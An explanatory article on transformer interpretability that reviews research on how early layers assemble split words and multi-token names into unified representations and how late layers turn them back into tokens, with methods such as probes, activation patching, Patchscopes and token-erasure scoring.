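# How transformers build objects and composites from tokens and turn them back into tokens

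## Tokens, layers and the idea of encoding then decoding

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, scores every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word or, in a transformer that processes images, a small patch of the image. Almost all large language models are transformers, and they write by repeatedly scoring the possible next tokens, picking one and appending it to the text.

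A person reads "the Eiffel Tower" as the name of one thing, but a transformer receives it as several tokens, which can be fragments of words, and must also produce its answer in tokens. In between, much of its computation seems to deal with words, named things and the relations between them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have a rough account in which early layers encode tokens into more meaningful units and late layers decode the results back into tokens.

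### Tokens

A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network receives it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several, and the splits have little to do with meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Meta's Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n|ort|he|astern and "Eiffel Tower" into E|iff|el|Tower. Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens and "hawaii" four.

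Vocabularies differ between models. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3-8b about 128,000, so some words that Llama-2-7b must assemble from several tokens are single tokens in Llama-3-8b.

The network then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The vector for "ort" is the same in "northeastern" as in any other word that contains that token. The network has to retrieve anything it has learned about northeastern things using four such vectors and their order.

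### What the layers do

Each position now has its own vector, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it by addition, but the stream itself does no computation. What one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

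A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP. With xᵢ for the vector at position i, and leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the update is:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head at position i compares the vector there with the vector at every position up to i, turns the results into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW to the stream. The matrix W is fixed after training and determines what the head copies. In language models of this kind, a head cannot use later positions, so "Tower" is the first position whose vector can draw on all four pieces of the name. Researchers therefore usually look for a whole word or name at its last token.

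The MLP works at one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of its neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. It then passes each activation through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of this as a memory lookup, in which each neuron responds to its own input pattern and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to its response. If attention has brought information about "E", "iff" and "el" to the position of "Tower", a neuron there can respond to the combination.

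After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at each position by the output matrix, or unembedding, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The products are scores called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and neuron, so each logit is also a sum with one term for each of these, ignoring normalization. The embedding's term can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of "Obama" after "Barack".

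The same vector thus starts as the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. At "Barack", it starts as "Barack" and should end as something close to "Obama". Since the task itself requires the vector's content to change, an account of encoding and decoding must also explain what the vector holds in the middle layers.

Most work in the field assumes that each internal vector is a sum of features, where a feature is a direction that stands for one property and the length along that direction gives the property's strength. In the classic example, from older word vectors, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector near "Paris". A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more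 features than they have dimensions, which works as long as few features are active at once. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, an informal summary by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats additivity as the key assumption and allows for features with more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

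### Objects and composites

An object is a word, name or thing that the network represents as one unit, though it may span several tokens in the input. A composite is a structure made of objects in which each object's place matters. In the sentence "Barack Obama photographed the Eiffel Tower", Obama and the tower are objects. The event is a composite, with one place for the photographer and one for the subject of the photograph. If the two names are swapped, the objects stay the same, but the sentence describes an impossible event in which the tower photographs Obama.

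Adding the vectors for Obama, photographing and the tower gives the same total whether Obama photographs the tower or the tower photographs Obama. The network must therefore record who did what to whom in some other way, and any mechanism that does this counts as binding.

Few papers use the words "object" and "composite". Feucht and colleagues write of lexical items, which are anything that functions as a single unit of meaning, including multi-token words, named entities such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg". An idiom has parts, but its meaning can't be worked out from them, so it counts as an object. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write of an "inner vocabulary" of words and names on which later layers operate. Other authors prefer "entities" or "concepts" for objects and mostly use "relations"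 for composites.

### Where the account comes from

The idea of encoding then decoding comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper about making neurons that people could understand. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models of 1 to 64 layers in which they changed the MLP's non-linear function so that strong activations can suppress weak ones. To test whether this helped, an evaluator spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages where it fired strongly, and judged whether a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

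With more neurons open to inspection, the researchers looked through the models with 16 or more layers and noticed that neurons in early and late layers behaved differently. Early neurons often fired on the last token of a longer word, such as the "ing" of Trend|ing. Kamoda and colleagues cite another example from the same work, a neuron for Libert|arian. Other early neurons fired on a token only in a particular context. Three separate neurons fired on "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English verb. Different neurons fired on the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and HTML.

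In the final layers, the pattern reversed. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", a step in spelling out st|rag|glers. Another fired on "n" and promoted "app", on the way to n|app|ies. The researchers interpreted these as extra entries in the output vocabulary, available only when the preceding tokens fit. In the middle layers, they found neurons for more abstract features, including one that fired on numbers only when they counted people and one that seemed to help with the columns of plain-text tables. They named the early process de-tokenization and the late one re-tokenization.

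The original transformer, a translation system, had a separate encoder and decoder, but the language models discussed here are a single stack of layers with the same structure. The architecture therefore doesn't impose encoding and decoding phases, and any difference in what early and late layers do has to come from training.

The 2022 observations are thin evidence, and Elhage and colleagues described the whole layout as "very preliminary". They selected examples and did not count how many neurons at each depth fit the pattern. They also found signs that their modified models passed further features along in small activations, which an inspection of strongly firing neurons would miss. The late neurons also have a more mundane explanation. A network could learn that "rag" often follows "st" in certain contexts without ever representing "stragglers", and the neuron would look much the same.

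The first half of the account is now widely accepted, at least as a working assumption. In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference, starting with detokenization. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* also puts detokenization at the start of the computation, but says the other three stages are "not consensus".

### Five tools and their limits

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the vectors inside a network. For example, to test whether the vector at "Tower" encodes that the tower is the thing photographed, the researcher collects many sentences, labels each noun as photographer or photographed, trains the probe on them and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the vectors, but not that the network uses it. Ferrando and colleagues stress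 this limit, which applies to much of the evidence on objects and composites. Attention may carry information to a position where no later layer uses it. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property itself from simpler information in the vectors. One check is to train the same probe on randomized labels and see how well it does.

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they save an activation from one run and insert it into another. If inserting an activation from "Paris is in" into the run on "Rome is in" changes the answer from Italy to France, the rest of the network evidently relies on some information in that activation. Which information the test identifies depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping a whole vector changes everything in it at once, so careful studies swap only one direction or a small subspace. Replacing activations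 with zeros or noise can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the damage, so a weak effect does not prove that a part was unused.

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training and ranks tokens at every layer, which shows how a prediction develops. But it only detects information that is already in the output format. The rankings in early layers are mostly hard to interpret, and on some models the method fails to give plausible results. It also can't directly identify an object such as the Eiffel Tower, which has no column of its own in the output matrix. At best, it can show a piece of the name or a related word. Variants such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens apply a mapping to the intermediate vector before multiplying it by the output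 matrix.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to describe a vector in words. The researchers run the model on a source text and take the vector at one position, transforming it if necessary. They then run a second prompt, which is written to elicit a description and contains a placeholder token. At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholder's vector with the one from the source text and let the run finish. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander as the vector was taken from deeper layers. The second run receives nothing else from the source text, but the researchers warn that its later layers can add knowledge that the vector did not contain.

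In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked for facts such as a country's currency, once through Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one run of a model into a second run, and once by giving the model the source text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the text alone scored 0.64 on average and Patchscopes 0.38; on Ministral-8B, the scores were 0.68 and 0.27. A correct "dollar" may therefore mean only that the vector identified the United States and the second run supplied the currency. This is a serious objection to claims that a vector already holds a thing's attributes. It has less force against the claim that several tokens have become one name, because that claim only requires the vector to identify the name, though even there the second run may complete an identification that the first only began.

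A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network that rewrites a vector z as a sum of a few entries dₖ from a dictionary with more entries than z has dimensions:

z = Σₖ hₖdₖ + error

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients hₖ, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then label the entries by looking at the text that activates them. Unlike a probe, the method does not require anyone to name the property in advance.

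The dictionary entries may not be the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data with known features, and three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites findings that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, and that plain logistic regression makes a better probe. A dictionary entry that activates on the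 Eiffel Tower suggests a feature the network might use, but researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it.

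## How pieces of a word are joined into one word

When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into un|h|appiness, a representation of the whole word can first form at "appiness", the last fragment. The main studies of detokenization describe two steps. In the earliest layers, attention heads at the last fragment copy information from the earlier fragments. The MLP there then turns the combined information into a vector close to the one the network would have if the word were a single token.

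The evidence for these two steps is fairly good, at least for English words in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about whether the MLP looks up a stored word or computes a vector from the fragments. Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7b, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, so Layer 1 is the second layer.

### Whole words at the last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether the network's vectors distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping those that usually start or end words in those positions. At each layer, they classified the last token's vector by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2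 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. The classifier made understandable mistakes, such as labelling the rare word "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

Such a classifier might only detect that certain fragments often occur together. To check, the researchers repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, and accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the signal depends on the word being complete. Some doubt remains, because the second-to-last position has no access to the last fragment and so has less evidence about which fragments go together.

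A stronger test is to recover the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into fragments, such as ca|ts. They then compared the vector at the last fragment with every entry in the input embedding matrix. This is the logit lens with the input matrix in place of the output matrix, because the aim is to identify the current word, not the next one. From layer 8 on, the closest entry was usually the original word, and at layer 15 this was true in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the closest entry was the original word in at least one layer.

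The method also worked on some typos. For example, the tokenizer splits "develoment", a misspelling of "development", into de|vel|oment. The vector at the last fragment matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of such cases at the best single layer, and in 66% when a match at any layer counted. Simply joining the fragments would preserve the misspelling, so the network must be doing more than that. Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

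Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to test words that have no token of their own, and so no entry to match. They inserted the last fragment's vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, and counted how often the model produced the original word. It did so in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5–7. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer, which the researchers take as a hint that the model has no unified representation of them. Both percentages are rough estimates, because the model may fail to repeat a word that the vector does identify, and it can fill in information missing from the vector when it processes the prompt.

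The two methods also peak at different depths, one around layer 6 and the other around layer 15. The logit lens requires the vector to resemble the word's entry in the embedding table, whereas Patchscopes only requires that later layers can use the vector. Neither method identifies the layer at which the word becomes available to the network. In the same early layers, information about the preceding tokens fades from the last position, which Feucht and colleagues call token erasure.

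### How attention finds the earlier fragments

To form "sapiens" from sap|iens, a head at "iens" has to give a high attention weight to "sap". Kamoda and colleagues showed that part of this weighting can be seen in GPT-2's parameters without running the model. They analysed only the first layer of the smallest version, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters.

In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. The network learns a separate p for every place in the input. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is therefore a product of two sums, which expands into six terms:

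score = (eᵢMeⱼ + pᵢMpⱼ + pᵢMeⱼ + eᵢMpⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ) / σⱼ

Each head's matrix M and vector b are fixed after training, and the σs come from the rescaling step before attention. Apart from the rescaling, the term eᵢMeⱼ depends only on which two tokens are involved, so it measures the affinity between them.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed its affinity with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "iens" had the highest affinity with "sap" (as in "sapiens") and the second highest with "Al" (as in "Aliens"). "Jackson" had the highest affinities with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then measured how well each head's affinities identify pairs of tokens that are often neighbours in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and two other heads scored about 0.8. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly attends to earlier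 copies of the current token.

Affinity alone would let "iens" attend to a "sap" from several paragraphs earlier. Two of the position terms counteract this. The term b·pⱼ rises steadily with j, so it is always highest for the nearest tokens, because a head can't attend to later ones. The term pᵢMpⱼ oscillates but also peaks close to the current position. On real text, head 7's attention weights were concentrated on nearby tokens, as predicted.

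The analysis explains why a head would attend to a nearby, matching fragment. It does not explain what stops the head from doing so when the current token is already a complete word, and the researchers name this as a limitation. Measurements suggest that Llama-2-7b is selective in this way. Kaplan and colleagues compared attention from the second half of a two-token word to the first half with attention from single-token words to the word before them. Attention was higher for the split words in layers 1 and 2 but lower in layers 3 to 17. Layer 0 showed no preference for fragments of the same word.

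### "Poor" and "error"

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not what effect the head has. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) designed an experiment to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they took words that exist as single tokens and split them into multiple tokens, so that they could compare each split word with its single-token version.

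They measure success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector of the intact word, both at layer 30. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Splits with higher canonicity more often led to the same prediction as the intact word. The most likely next token matched in 78% of cases in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

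The splits a linguist would choose aren't necessarily the ones the model joins successfully. The split sh|own has a canonicity of 0.96, while show|n, the linguist's choice, has only 0.29. After ad|vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", but after advance|d it predicts "raft" and "iet", evidently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

The experiment uses pairs of splits that share one fragment, where one split succeeds and the other fails. In 6,409 pairs, the splits share the last fragment, as in po|or (canonicity 0.91) and err|or (0.48). In another 6,254 pairs, they share the first fragment, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51).

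When a model processes po|or and err|or, both runs start with the same embedding for "or" at position 2. Before Layer 1, patching any component at this position makes no difference, because nothing useful has arrived from position 1 yet. In Layer 1, attention at "or" brings in information from "po" in one run and from "err" in the other. Busigin and Pinter replaced only this attention output in the err|or run with the one from the po|or run and let the rest of the computation continue. The first position still held "err", and the embedding of "or" was unchanged.

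If the attention output carries what identifies the word, the final vector should move towards "poor". It did. Across all such pairs, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 without the patch to 0.69 with it, while the successful split itself reaches 0.91. The patch therefore closed this share of the gap:

(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

No other single component closed as much of the gap, and an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The patch also raised the share of runs in which the top next token matched the one after the intact successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. The share for the successful splits was 60.4%. When Busigin and Pinter tried the patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words by the same measure, so the effect is mostly specific to joining fragments.

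For fo|lder and fo|od, the results were reversed. Attention copies information from the same "fo" in both runs, and its outputs at position 2 were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Swapping them closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The MLP swap also carries over information about "lder" itself, so this result alone doesn't prove that the MLP combines the fragments. But swapping MLP outputs also had an effect of up to 28%, at Layer 2, in pairs like po|or and err|or, where the last fragment is the same. The output of these early MLPs therefore depends on both fragments.

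Three attention heads do most of the copying. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 closed 7% as a pair, and all three together closed 39%. Their outputs are only weakly aligned with the word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, while the average for the other heads is slightly negative. Busigin and Pinter describe this as a small nudge in the right direction, which the MLP uses to assemble the word.

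When they set the output of the Layer 1 MLP to zero at the last fragment, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the Layer 0 MLP lowered it by a similar amount, but removing any single MLP after Layer 3 left it above 0.93. A single direction at Layer 2 already predicts whether a split will succeed. It separated the most successful fifth of splits from the least successful fifth with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, and scored 0.97 for words inside real sentences.

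### Relays in longer words

In words of more than two fragments, the fragments in between play an active part, so the last position doesn't just collect information from each fragment directly. Busigin and Pinter built pairs of words, up to six tokens long, that differ only in the first token, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. They patched the entire stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to find out when it held enough information to close 80% of the gap. This happened at Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words and Layer 6 for six-token words. When three-token words differed only in the middle fragment, it happened at Layer 3. The layer therefore depends on how far the distinguishing fragment is from the end, as well as on the number of fragments.

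To test the fragments in between, the researchers corrupted a successful run by replacing the vectors at these positions, such as "ic" and "ipa", with those from the failed run. The tokens at these positions are the same in both runs, so any harm must come from changing the information about the first fragment that these positions had picked up and would have passed on. Canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and these windows moved about one layer deeper with each step along the word, as they would if information were travelling from fragment to fragment. In five-token words, corrupting all the intermediate positions at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from corrupting each one separately, so some of the routes can apparently substitute for one another.

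Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that the beginnings of words emerged before whole words in several languages, including English and Gujarati. They were looking for new vocabulary entries for languages whose words current tokenizers split excessively. In Qwen3, for example, Odia takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. They applied a Patchscopes prompt to every fragment of a word and checked whether the model would produce any stretch of the word up to that point. In L|ay|la, the vector at "ay" gave "Lay" at the first layer, and the vector at "la" gave "Layla" at the fifth.

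These intermediate units fit well with the relays. The position of "ay" could pass on "Lay" as one unit, so the position of "la" would not need to collect "L" separately. Nobody has tested this directly. Mehta and colleagues did not intervene on the partial words, and the relay experiments measured only how much information passes through a position, not whether it takes the form of a partial word.

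### Differences between models

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in every model. The attention step came first, and the MLP step came at the same depth or soon after. The number of layers the process takes depends on how a model represents position. Six of the models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Five use learned position embeddings like GPT-2's, with a separate vector for each absolute position. BLOOM-7B1 uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance.

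| Position encoding | Models | Layer for 2 tokens | Layer for 3 tokens | Layer for 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7b, Gemma-2-2B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo-1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The table gives the first layer at which patching the stream at the last fragment closes 80% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter summarise the results as 1–5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5–10 for models with learned positions. Size, training data and tokenizer don't explain the difference. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share their training data and tokenizer, but patching at Layer 1 closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is larger, but patching also closes 59.9% of the gap in Pythia-1B, which uses rotary encoding and is smaller than GPT-Neo.

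The proposed explanation is that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, while a head with learned positions must first determine which token that is. The researchers have not tested this, and with only twelve models, some other difference between the groups could be responsible. Kamoda and colleagues found the right affinities in the first-layer weights of the smallest GPT-2, but in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the stream at Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, so most of the joining in those models happens after the first layer.

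Models with similar depths can still arrange their vectors differently. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how closely a whole word's vector resembles the sum of its fragments' vectors. They used 3,432 English words that exist as single tokens but can also be split into two, such as li|mit. They ran each fragment through the model separately and added the two vectors. Because the sums may be oriented differently from the whole-word vectors, they looked for a single rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖, where the rows of X are the sums and the rows of Y are the whole-word vectors. They fitted W on 2,745 words, then checked whether each of the other 687 words had the whole-word vector nearest to its rotated sum.

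The six models, from five families, fell into three groups. In Aya-expanse and Gemma2, the sums matched the whole words well at all depths. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good in earlier layers and broke down later. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate at the embedding layer and almost disappeared after that. The base versions of the models, without instruction tuning, fell into the same groups. In every model, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "dog".

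When Peng and colleagues instead ran the two fragments through the model in the same input and added their vectors, the match improved in all six models, and in the Llama models it became high in the middle layers. They suggest that some models can compose a word by adding separate fragments, while others need to process the fragments in the same context. Detokenization also predicts the Llama result. With both fragments in the input, the second fragment's vector already represents something close to the whole word, and adding the first fragment's vector may not change it much.

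The groups also differed in how well a probe could read the number of letters from the summed vectors. In all models, this was easiest in the early layers, harder in the middle and somewhat easier again at the end, but the Llama models lost the information fastest. A probe for whether a word is a root scored above 80% throughout, against 56% for a random baseline. These results are correlations on two-token English words, with no intervention on the network, but they are a reason not to treat Llama as typical. Gemma and Llama both use rotary encoding and both join fragments within a few layers in Busigin and Pinter's tests, yet Peng and colleagues found them at opposite extremes.

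### Removing the word

If later layers rely on the assembled word, removing it should impair them. In the typo experiment, Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs alone. For 70% of the words, at least one MLP output matched the correct word (the paper's introduction gives 85%), usually a few layers before the residual stream did. They then split words such as eat|ing and zeroed the MLP outputs at the suffix that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. Recovery of the whole word from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

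That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the same lens to select the outputs to remove and to measure the damage. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% before any removals, 74% after random removals and 41% after they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, so the model evidently uses those outputs. It is less clear how this fits with Busigin and Pinter's result that no single MLP after Layer 3 matters much, though Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word, and the two papers measure success differently.

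Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models text split into single-character tokens. They compared the vector at each character with the embedding table and counted an original token as recovered if it was among the top five matches anywhere in the input. At the best layer, the share recovered was about 96% in Gemma-2-9B, 56–71% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51–55% in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the question set. A word counts even if it appears at the wrong place, but they report that a stricter version led to the same conclusions.

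They then removed each word from the vectors at its own characters. With h for the vector and w for the word's direction in the output matrix, the operation is:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

When Yang and colleagues did this from the early layers on, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell substantially. When they started later, it hardly changed, as one would expect if the network had already used the word by then. Blocking attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers also reduced the number of words they could recover. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in early layers, but removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. Removing the much larger number that became readable later made little difference. The network may therefore no longer use a word at a layer where a lens can read it.

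Across models, higher recovery does not reliably go with better performance. When given single characters on the easier of two sets of science questions, Qwen recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen may represent words in ways that do not resemble the embedding table, or it may use the characters in some other way. The method also uses the input table to look for words and the output matrix to remove them, and these two matrices are separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

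### Retrieval or computation

Kaplan and colleagues interpret the MLP as retrieving words from an inner lexicon, which fits the common view of the MLP as a memory lookup. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last fragment by a factor α, from 0 to 4, before adding it to the stream. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1 and then declined. Because they found no threshold or step, they concluded that the MLP composes the word continuously.

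The smooth curve shows that later layers respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but it does not show how the MLP produced that output. The factor α scales the output after the MLP has produced it, so it would scale a vector retrieved whole from memory in the same way as one computed afresh. A more direct test would vary the strength of the signal that attention sends into the MLP and check whether the output changes gradually or switches from one word to another.

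The two positions are also closer than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", in contrast to a key–value dictionary, and expect a word's representation to combine several vectors, possibly from more than one layer. Retrieval of that kind could look continuous. Their experiments show that MLP outputs resembling the whole word appear before the word does in the residual stream, and that the model needs them. These results fit either a store of words or an MLP that has learned general rules for combining fragments. Mehta and colleagues favour a compositional lexicon, with pieces like "Lay" as intermediate entries.

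The strongest causal evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter, who could test only words that also exist as a single token, because canonicity requires an intact version for comparison. They leave open whether the mechanism is the same for other words. "Poor" has its own entry in the embedding table, so the network needs to assemble it from po|or only when someone forces the split. "Layla" in Qwen3 or a rare technical term has no such entry, so anything the network has learned about the whole word must be stored in its layers. Retrieval might matter more for these words. So far, the evidence that the early layers assemble them at all rests mainly on Patchscopes.

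## How several words become one named thing with attributes

Neither "Star" nor "Wars" on its own has much to do with a series of films. As with a split word, the model usually can't form a vector for the whole name until the last token. But Feucht and colleagues point out that the tokens "The", "E" and "iff" may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

A model also links a name to facts that the tokens do not contain, such as the tower's location and height. The usual account has three steps. Early layers recognise the name at its last token. The MLPs at that position then add information about the thing, which researchers call enrichment. When the next token depends on a particular fact, attention heads in later layers extract that fact and move it to the position where the model predicts the token. The evidence for this account is good for GPT-2 and similar models but more mixed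 for newer ones. Researchers still can't explain how the MLPs look up the facts.

### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues tested how well a name's tokens can still be predicted from the vector at the end of the name. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained five linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe takes the vector at one position and predicts one token, which is the token three, two or one places back, the current token, or the next one. They then tested the probes on prompts about named subjects, using only prompts that the model completes correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b).

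At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, a probe could soon recover neither "Star" nor "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". The last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia showed the same drop. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and at single-token names the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. Feucht and colleagues interpret this erasure as a sign of the process that forms lexical items.

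They then used this footprint to search for lexical items. A sequence of n tokens from position p to position q gets an erasure score:

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) · δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)

The index t runs over the positions from p to q, and i takes the values −2 and −1. The term δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if that token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. The term δ(q, 0) measures how much less readable the last token becomes at its own position. The denominator is the number of terms, so that long sequences don't score higher just for being long.

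For Cal|g|ary, the formula has seven terms. Four raise the word's score: the loss of "ary", "g" and "Cal" at the last position, and the loss of "Cal" at "g". The other three penalise any loss of the tokens before the word. The penalty also lowers the score of incomplete pieces. For example, g|ary scores worse than the whole word because "Cal", which becomes unreadable at "g", is now outside the sequence.

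To divide a document into units, Feucht and colleagues scored every possible token sequence and selected from the highest score down, skipping any that overlapped with an earlier choice. In a passage on the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58, "flat ninths" 0.34, and ", and fast whole" 0.02. They applied this method to 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once, which gave 1,808 entries for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b.

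In Llama-2-7b, 30.6% of the entries were multi-token words and 14.3% were named entities. The list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles and 1.6% of the names. Recall fell to 0.2–0.3% when Feucht and colleagues used any of four other layers instead of layer 9. The list includes "North Dakota" and "northernmost", but also "enn State" and "0 Women". A run on another text collection produced a row of 72 equals signs. In Llama-3-8b, at most 5% of the entries were words or names. Many were longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", and Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the model's larger token vocabulary. But that list also includes "an unincorpor", and the method may simply work less well on Llama-3-8b.

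The score can also rise for reasons other than erasure. The loss of tokens inside a three-token sequence can add at most 4/7, or 0.57, to the score. The highest-scoring entry from that other collection, "lower case", has three tokens but scored 0.74. By the formula, the rest must come from tokens outside the sequence that were easier to read at layer 9 than at layer 1.

Erasure is only indirect evidence that a whole has formed, because it shows only that the parts become harder to read. A linear probe can fail because the information has changed form. A vector that identifies *Star Wars* still implies that the previous token was "Star", but a probe trained on ordinary text may be unable to recover that token from it. Enrichment could also cause erasure as a side effect, since information about the tokens would make up a smaller share of the vector once the MLPs had added many facts.

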